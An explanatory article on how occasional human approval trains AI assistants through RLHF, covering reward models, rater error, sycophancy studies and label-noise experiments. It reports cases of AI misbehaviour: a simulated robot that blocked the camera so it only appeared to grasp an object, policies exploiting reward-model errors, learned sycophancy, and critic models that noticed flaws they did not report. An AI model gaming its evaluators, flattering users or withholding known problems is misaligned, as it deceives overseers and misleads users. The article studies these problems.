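# The reliability of occasional human approval as a training signal for AI assistants

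## What is approval feedback and how does it train an assistant?

Approval feedback is a person's judgment that an AI assistant's response is good, bad, or better than another response. Companies that build assistants collect it by paying annotators to compare responses under written guidelines and by gathering signals from users of the product, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction or an edit that the user keeps. A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose judgment is used in training.

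Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an everyday question, but people can recognise one. They also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, counts this among the core reasons the data works so well. However, these judgments cover a small share of what an assistant writes, arrive irregularly and are sometimes wrong. How good the assistant can become depends on how the training process extends them to everything else it does.

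That process starts with a language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can continue text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the format of a reply. This step is called instruction tuning. They then use approval feedback to train the model further, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

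### One prompt, step by step

In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The model in training, called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses, writes two answers. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single quick run-through and gives permission to rest. A rater might prefer the second, more supportive answer. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a winner and a loser before training. Both answers may be wrong, since the winner only has to be preferred to the other.

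To get from that one choice to a score for responses nobody has judged, developers fit a reward model. They take a language model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned one, and add a small layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Then they adjust its parameters until the numbers fit the raters' choices. The standard recipe borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

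$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. If the supportive answer scores one point higher than the blunt one, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Because the same parameters score every response, a comparison from one panicking user also affects how the model scores responses to other anxious prompts, whether or not the same preference applies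 there.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve the rater. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that served as a template for ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and about 31,000 for this last stage. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that training raises it directly and the developer hopes that quality rises with it.

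Left to itself, this process can push the policy into text unlike anything the raters saw. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the measure of distance). With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training maximises

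$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second grows when the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The developer sets $\beta$, the price of moving.

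This problem has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of its score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the blunt answer and the supportive one, and the reward model scores the supportive one a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes the supportive answer 2.7 times as often as the blunt one, or 73% of the time, which is also the share of raters the reward model predicts will prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. So a low penalty turns a moderate majority among raters into something the assistant does almost every time. Actual training moves toward this solution but doesn't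 fully reach it.

### Thumbs instead of pairs

Most AI products collect feedback from users through a button next to a single response. Paid annotators can compare two answers, but a user usually wants only one, and reading a second takes time. ChatGPT does sometimes show two responses side by side. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT among the signals that shape the company's models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists feedback from thumbs buttons among the user data the company may use.

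A click of this kind has no partner to compare with, so developers fit the reward model as a classifier. Let $a = 1$ for a thumbs-up and $a = 0$ for a thumbs-down, and let $p = \sigma(r(x,y))$ be the predicted probability of approval. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\big[a \log p + (1-a)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given label. If the reward model predicts approval with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the user clicks thumbs-up and 2.3 when the user clicks thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on this loss at Meta, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The label was 1 if a user of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on a response and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could mean that the user disliked the response or just didn't react to it.

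The comparison loss uses two responses to the same prompt, so anything that would raise both scores equally, such as an easy question or a rater's good mood, cancels out. These effects remain in the single-label loss, where a cheerful user who likes everything raises the score of whatever the assistant wrote. The reward model then has to separate the quality of the response from the circumstances of the rating.

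Some methods do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy's own probabilities imply a score. Direct Preference Optimization puts this implied score into the Bradley-Terry loss. Two methods for single labels, KTO and BCO, push the implied score of a thumbs-up response above a reference point and that of a thumbs-down response below it. They differ mainly in the reference point. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that KTO uses the average implied score of other responses in the same training batch, or zero if that average is negative, while BCO averages over contrasting responses, which keeps every label informative.

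### The 2017 experiments

RLHF took its modern form before chat assistants existed. Systems such as TAMER (2009) had learned from human ratings, and two research groups introduced learning from comparisons in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). These methods needed too much human time to train large neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that reduced that time enough to train such networks on simulated robots and Atari video games.

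The researchers hid the true score of each task from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. They marked which clip was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry loss, with the predicted reward summed over each clip. To account for rater error, they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, however obvious the right choice. The agent acted, the contractors compared clips, and the reward model trained in parallel, so the agent never waited for a person.

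On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons per task performed close to one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents learned substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested. The team also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an agent in a driving game learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated experience.

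In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, people judged at most 0.55% of what the agent did. According to the appendix, each clip lasted 25 timesteps and a full run lasted 50 million, so the 5,500 comparisons, at two clips each, covered at most 275,000 timesteps. The reward model scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which the judged episodes train the reward model and the agent uses the unjudged ones to explore and improve.

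The team also ran the same method with a program that compared clips by their true score, and human judgments were generally less effective. On the robotics tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a programmed one, except on one task where human judgments did better. On the games, human feedback often did only as well as the program did with 40% fewer labels. The team suspected this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because the short clips confused the raters. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers took part, counted Breakout as a failure too.

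Later that year OpenAI released the tools as open-source software called RL-Teacher. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher as a way to train AIs "via occasional human feedback rather than hand-crafted reward functions". It consisted of a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page where people compared clips. A sample command in the instructions collected 175 human labels before training a simulated robot arm.

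By 2025 and 2026, approval had become one of several rewards that developers combine in training. Others include verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a mathematical answer or running code, and rubrics, which are written criteria that another language model uses to grade the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), mixing rewards is appealing because reward models built on preferences apply to almost any request but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Some developers also include user signals. Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's existing rewards in April 2025.

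### What makes the signal reliable

The reward model's score is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is the quality the developer wants and $e$ is the error. The exact solution weights each response by $\exp\big((q+e)/\beta\big)$, so a point of error changes the policy as much as a point of real improvement. Four conditions determine how large the errors are and which responses they affect, and therefore whether occasional approval yields a good assistant.

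Raters' judgments have to track the quality of the answers. Random rating mistakes add label noise, which a larger number of judgments can average out. But if a rater always prefers the more flattering answer, the reward model learns to score flattery as quality. This error is systematic, so more labels of the same kind reinforce it.

The judged cases also have to be representative of the rest, because the reward model extrapolates from them. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons are collected at the start of training, while the agent still plays badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips contained too little of the behaviour that mattered later. The team's remedy was to keep collecting judgments as the agent learned, at a gradually falling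 rate. The same problem arises for an assistant when users react to some kinds of conversation and hardly ever to others.

Training must then credit the feedback to the right action. This is simple in standard RLHF, where an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response gets a single score. A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation is harder to assign. The user may be approving of advice from five messages earlier, but the training data will attach the rating to the assistant's last message.

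Finally, the policy must not learn to exploit the errors that remain. This happened in 2017, when OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object. Raters judged it through a camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which fixed that particular case. A KL penalty offers more general protection because it limits how far the policy can move towards responses that merely look good. But it penalizes all movement away from the starting model, so a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting errors also limits real improvement.

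## How often do raters misjudge, and in which direction?

A recorded preference shows which answer a rater chose but not why. Suppose a rater compares the two replies to the user who was panicking about a presentation and marks the blunt one as better. She may have misread the screen, or she may simply like blunt advice. She may mistake a firm tone for competence, and do the same on every other prompt. Or she and all her colleagues may be eight hours into a shift of distressing material, which has changed how they react to sympathy. The recorded data is the same in each case, but the effects on a reward model differ greatly.

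Combining several raters' votes corrects most random mistakes. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of five picks it 97% of the time. But voting makes systematic error worse. If people tend to prefer the worse answer to a particular prompt, so that each rater picks the better one only 45% of the time, a majority of five picks the better one 41% of the time and a majority of a thousand almost never does.

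Differences of taste aren't errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. More labels show how many people hold each preference, but a reward model that gives each answer one score still has to favor one preference over the other. Errors caused by shared working conditions behave like systematic error while the conditions last, and may disappear when they change. A colleague who checks the labels on the same shift would probably confirm the mistaken ones.

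Having the same person judge the same thing twice can help tell these causes apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies scored out of 100. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items where the same annotator had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs (20%).

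Forty-four of these conflicts involved the same prompt and reply, and the team sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. The same person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it looked balanced one day and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers relied on their own judgment and sorted only ratings that had already conflicted, so these shares don't describe ratings in general. Still, they suggest that much of what looks like carelessness comes from asking people to score things they have no view about.

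Ghafouri and colleagues point out that retesting annotators doesn't reveal when they interpret an instruction differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass a retest, because each applies the same meaning every time. The remedy is a clearer instruction, even though their disagreement looks like a difference of taste.

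### Agreement is not accuracy

Early RLHF projects reported how often two people preferred the same response, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who trained InstructGPT, found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed about 77% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons.

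Such agreement rates partly reflect how annotators are hired. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that the InstructGPT team, when choosing annotators, used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off and compared candidates' rankings with the researchers' rankings. Annotators chosen this way will tend to agree with each other, whether or not the researchers were right.

If one answer really is better, and raters make unrelated mistakes, there is a simple link between agreement and accuracy. Two raters who are each right with probability $a$ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

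$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Under this formula, 73% agreement corresponds to 84% accuracy and 63% agreement to about 76%. But the formula assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated. If every rater believes the same fluent falsehood, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Conversely, raters with different tastes can disagree half the time without anyone making a mistake.

Agreement between raters is even more misleading when they are looking for something rare. Suppose a fifth of answers contain a factual error, and each of two raters independently misses three-quarters of the errors but never raises a false alarm. They will still give the same verdict on 92.5% of answers, mostly because both click "no error".

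*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported 85% agreement between two trained research assistants who judged whether 388 sentences described potentially harmful actions. One assistant said yes to 85% of the sentences and the other to 97%. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree about 83% of the time. The researchers had deliberately selected harmful sentences, so the high rates are expected, but the agreement figure adds almost no information beyond those rates.

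Figures for current preference labelling are scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of their methodology sections gave no agreement statistics. The best recent figures measure how consistent individual annotators are. In the PluriHarms dataset, annotators score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 281 cases in which one annotator had scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a technical rephrasing of it. This inconsistency also limits how closely annotators can agree with one another.

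### Confident wording hides mistakes

Measuring raters' accuracy requires someone who knows the right answer. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and another marked specific errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. To supply the right answers, the three researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

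The table gives the share of answers in which each side found a factual error, leaving out answers where the model refused the request.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate for normal answers and about an eleventh for assertive ones. They also ranked the tones in reverse, reporting the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers' sample works out at about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could be chance, but the undercount is much too large to be chance. The researchers also weren't neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing.

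In a companion experiment that used the same method of marking errors, Hosking and colleagues measured how well crowdworkers agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.64 for factual errors, which the team considered good, and 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot.

Overall quality ratings, the kind of judgment used to train a reward model, reflected factual accuracy even less. The team estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, and found that refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it far less. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could be partly because better answers sound more confident, but the cautious versions got the lowest quality scores despite having the fewest factual errors. A policy trained with a reward model based on such ratings can learn to sound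 certain.

First impressions seem to explain part of this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. They rated it lower than the answer it was paired with more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it down for factual errors and for contradicting itself, though an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to have either fault. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether an answer is bad and then find faults to match.

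Crowdworkers in the study also gave longer answers higher scores, up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. This is weaker evidence of misjudgment because the researchers didn't vary length on purpose, and longer answers may well contain more useful information.

### Answers that agree with the user

Raters also seem to favour answers that tell users they are right, which can teach a model sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features.

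It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

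Optimisation can magnify a six-point difference. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score advantage of 0.24. With the low penalty from the earlier example, $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would write the agreeable answer about 11 times as often as an alternative that was equally likely before optimisation.

But agreeing with a user is often right, and the analysis by Sharma and colleagues didn't separate warranted agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate them at Meta. They had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and rate how far each answer endorsed it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of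 three human labels 92% of the time.

The team applied this grader to three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Most often the two answers validated the user equally. In the remaining pairs, people preferred the more validating answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

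The validation was often deserved. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more validating answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 or 15 percentage points in the two older datasets. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more validating answer led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that human feedback teaches flattery because annotators like agreement. They suspect that the task matters, since Chatbot Arena visitors pick a personal favourite while Community Alignment frames the choice more explicitly around values. The preference for flattery therefore seems to depend on who rates and what they are asked, both of which a developer can change. A reward model may still become sycophantic if it learns to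 favour agreement from cases where the user was right and applies that preference where the user is wrong.

Both studies analysed choices that people had already made, so neither can prove that agreement itself caused the preference. Sharma and colleagues also tested this directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they prepared a helpful correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They used a reward model to select the persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

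Crowdworkers usually preferred truthful responses, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken beliefs belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers had no stake in them, and those who chose wrongly had been persuaded. What looks like a preference for agreement is therefore partly ignorance, and it should be strongest on the subjects raters know least about. The researchers call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

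Users who rate advice about their own lives do have a stake. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns.

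In every experiment, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, or roughly half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. In the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The sycophantic replies made participants more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts, and also made them less willing to apologise or make amends. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment.

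For a company that trains on user ratings, this is the most worrying of the results, because the raters are the people being flattered. But according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of condemnation, and a tactful reply that still disagreed might have been rated higher. The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts that no outsider had judged, so some of those participants may have been in the right.

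### Do working conditions change judgments?

Inconsistent raters may also lean in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A safety filter trained on the full data would presumably be more permissive than one trained without their ratings.

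Severe raters may also look steady just because the scale ends at 100, since someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study didn't test whether dropping the inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model. It found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

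Unsteady judgment might come from raters' circumstances rather than their stable traits. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that reward models learn this preference. They say they have no direct evidence of this from preference raters.

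Their model of the effect is simple. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers the comforting answer, $f$ the share of judgments that people make under stress, and $\delta$ the change that stress causes. The reward model then learns from

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of judgments come from stressed raters, and stress raises their preference for a response by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference is measured as 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this three-point error.

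When raters in the same workplace judge alike, each extra rater adds less new information. In a cluster of $n$ raters whose judgments have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent opinions shrinks by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. A workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, is worth about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure, but no larger. Agreement checks won't reveal the shift, because they compare stressed raters with equally stressed colleagues. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

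The indirect evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented violent material, high quotas and little psychological support. Some of the same contractors supply preference raters, but public records don't show how often the same people do both jobs or whether one job affects the other. The indirect evidence also includes psychological research showing that people use their mood as a guide when they evaluate things.

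Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing content a rater has seen, the more they should prefer validating answers. Testing this requires individual rating histories, which the companies keep private. Other predictions concern the finished models, which should offer extra comfort mainly on prompts about grief, loneliness or crisis rather than on all prompts. Companies could also train for that pattern on purpose, so finding it wouldn't prove that rater stress caused it. The proposed pilot study compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. It can show whether the measures of comfort work, but not whether stress caused the comfort, particularly since GPT-4o rather than people rated the new comparisons used to train that model.

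### Can AI help raters judge better?

Many of these errors come from a lack of time or knowledge, so an obvious remedy is to help raters. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts online and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers, but the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. Researchers at OpenAI have gone further by having a language model point out possible flaws for the rater to consider.

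Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that humans had written to mislead. However, the researchers found signs that even large models could detect problems that they didn't mention in their critiques, so an answer may still have flaws when the critic reports none.

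In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record each one, so the right answers were known. A model trained to write critiques caught more of these bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks unrelated to code. On naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The inserted bugs are stronger evidence, because the 63% figure is itself an approval rating and has the same weaknesses.

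The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. A rater who believes such a report will mark down a correct answer, a mistake they would have avoided without help. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so people filtered out some of the false alarms. Today's models are much stronger than those in either experiment, so the detection rates are surely out of date. It is less clear whether raters have become better at rejecting false criticisms, which may also have become more convincing.

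An experiment on fact-checking suggests that raters often don't reject a model's explanation when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers either search results or a language model's explanation of whether a claim was true. People given explanations were faster than those given search results and about as accurate overall, but they trusted wrong explanations too much. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, although it didn't make people significantly more accurate than search results did. Help of this kind replaces many scattered human errors with the errors of one model, which averaging won't remove because all the raters share them.

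Critiques also work best where a rater can check them. A programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real. Someone told that they were right to fall out with their sister can't test the reply that way, and missing information isn't the problem. A critic could point out that the reply ignored the sister's side, which Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic replies tended to do, but nobody in these experiments tested whether this would change the rating.

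Replacing the rater with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values from thousands, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. When the values were picked at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

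## How much rater error can training absorb?

Critiques and AI judges catch only some of raters' mistakes, so reward models are trained on some wrong labels. The harm depends on how often raters err, and even more on whether they err equally often about every kind of answer.

Let $\mu$ be the probability that a rater marks a good response as bad, and $\nu$ the probability that a rater marks a bad response as good. These are the flip rates. A response earns a good mark if it is good and the rater recognises this, or if it is bad and the rater misses the fault:

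$$P(\text{marked good}) = (1-\mu)\,P(\text{truly good}) + \nu\,\big(1-P(\text{truly good})\big)$$

$$P(\text{marked good}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{truly good}) + \nu$$

With perfect raters, the share of good marks equals the share of good responses. Rater errors shrink every measured difference in quality by the factor $1-\mu-\nu$. They also add a constant $\nu$ to the share of good marks, since raters mark some bad responses as good.

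### When raters err equally often about every answer

Suppose an assistant's answers to tax questions are good 90% of the time when it first asks about the user's circumstances, and 40% of the time when it answers straight away. Raters mark a quarter of good answers bad and a quarter of bad answers good, so $\mu = \nu = 0.25$. They will mark 70% of the answers good when the assistant asks first and 45% when it doesn't.

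The better approach still comes out ahead, and a reward model with enough data will learn to prefer it. But the gap has halved from 50 points to 25, and the marks themselves vary more. The number of labels it takes to tell two rates apart is proportional to the variance of the labels divided by the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of

$$\frac{(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.45 \times 0.55)/0.25^2}{(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.60)/0.50^2} \approx 5.5$$

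The number of labels needed rises steeply as raters get closer to guessing. With both flip rates at 30%, the developer needs at least 6 times as many labels as with perfect raters. This rises to at least 25 times as many at 40% and at least 100 times as many at 45%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

Reinforcement learning can also absorb some reward errors, even though the policy learns from its own rewarded mistakes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. In their equations, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of $J = 1-\mu-\nu$. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. They then trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted,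 its accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise mainly affects how fast the policy learns. The slowdown can be severe. With perfect feedback, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so a tenfold cut takes about three times as much training. If raters sometimes reject good answers, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the same cut takes ten times as much.

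### When raters err more about some answers than others

This analysis assumes that the same two flip rates apply to every answer, but real raters' error rates vary with the answer. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, missed far more of the errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

Suppose a confident but weak answer is good only 30% of the time. Its tone is persuasive, so raters approve of it 60% of the time when it is bad and reject it only 5% of the time when it is good. A careful answer is good 80% of the time, but its hedging puts raters off. They reject it 25% of the time when it is good and approve of it only 10% of the time when it is bad. The approval rates are

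$$\text{confident: } (1 - 0.05 - 0.60) \times 0.3 + 0.60 = 0.705$$

$$\text{careful: } (1 - 0.25 - 0.10) \times 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.62$$

So the weak answer scores higher. $J$ is positive for both kinds of answer (0.35 and 0.65), so raters do better than chance on each, but the order reverses because they are much more lenient towards one kind than the other. The careful answer would come out ahead by chance about one time in six with 50 labels for each answer, and almost never with 1,000. Collecting more labels therefore only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order.

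### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers test how much error real training tolerates by reversing some of the preferences in a dataset and measuring the damage. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on partly reversed preferences. They measured how often its answers beat those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, ten extra points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

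The steepening curve matches the arithmetic above. It also suggests that training can tolerate the usual rate of annotation error, since Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong.

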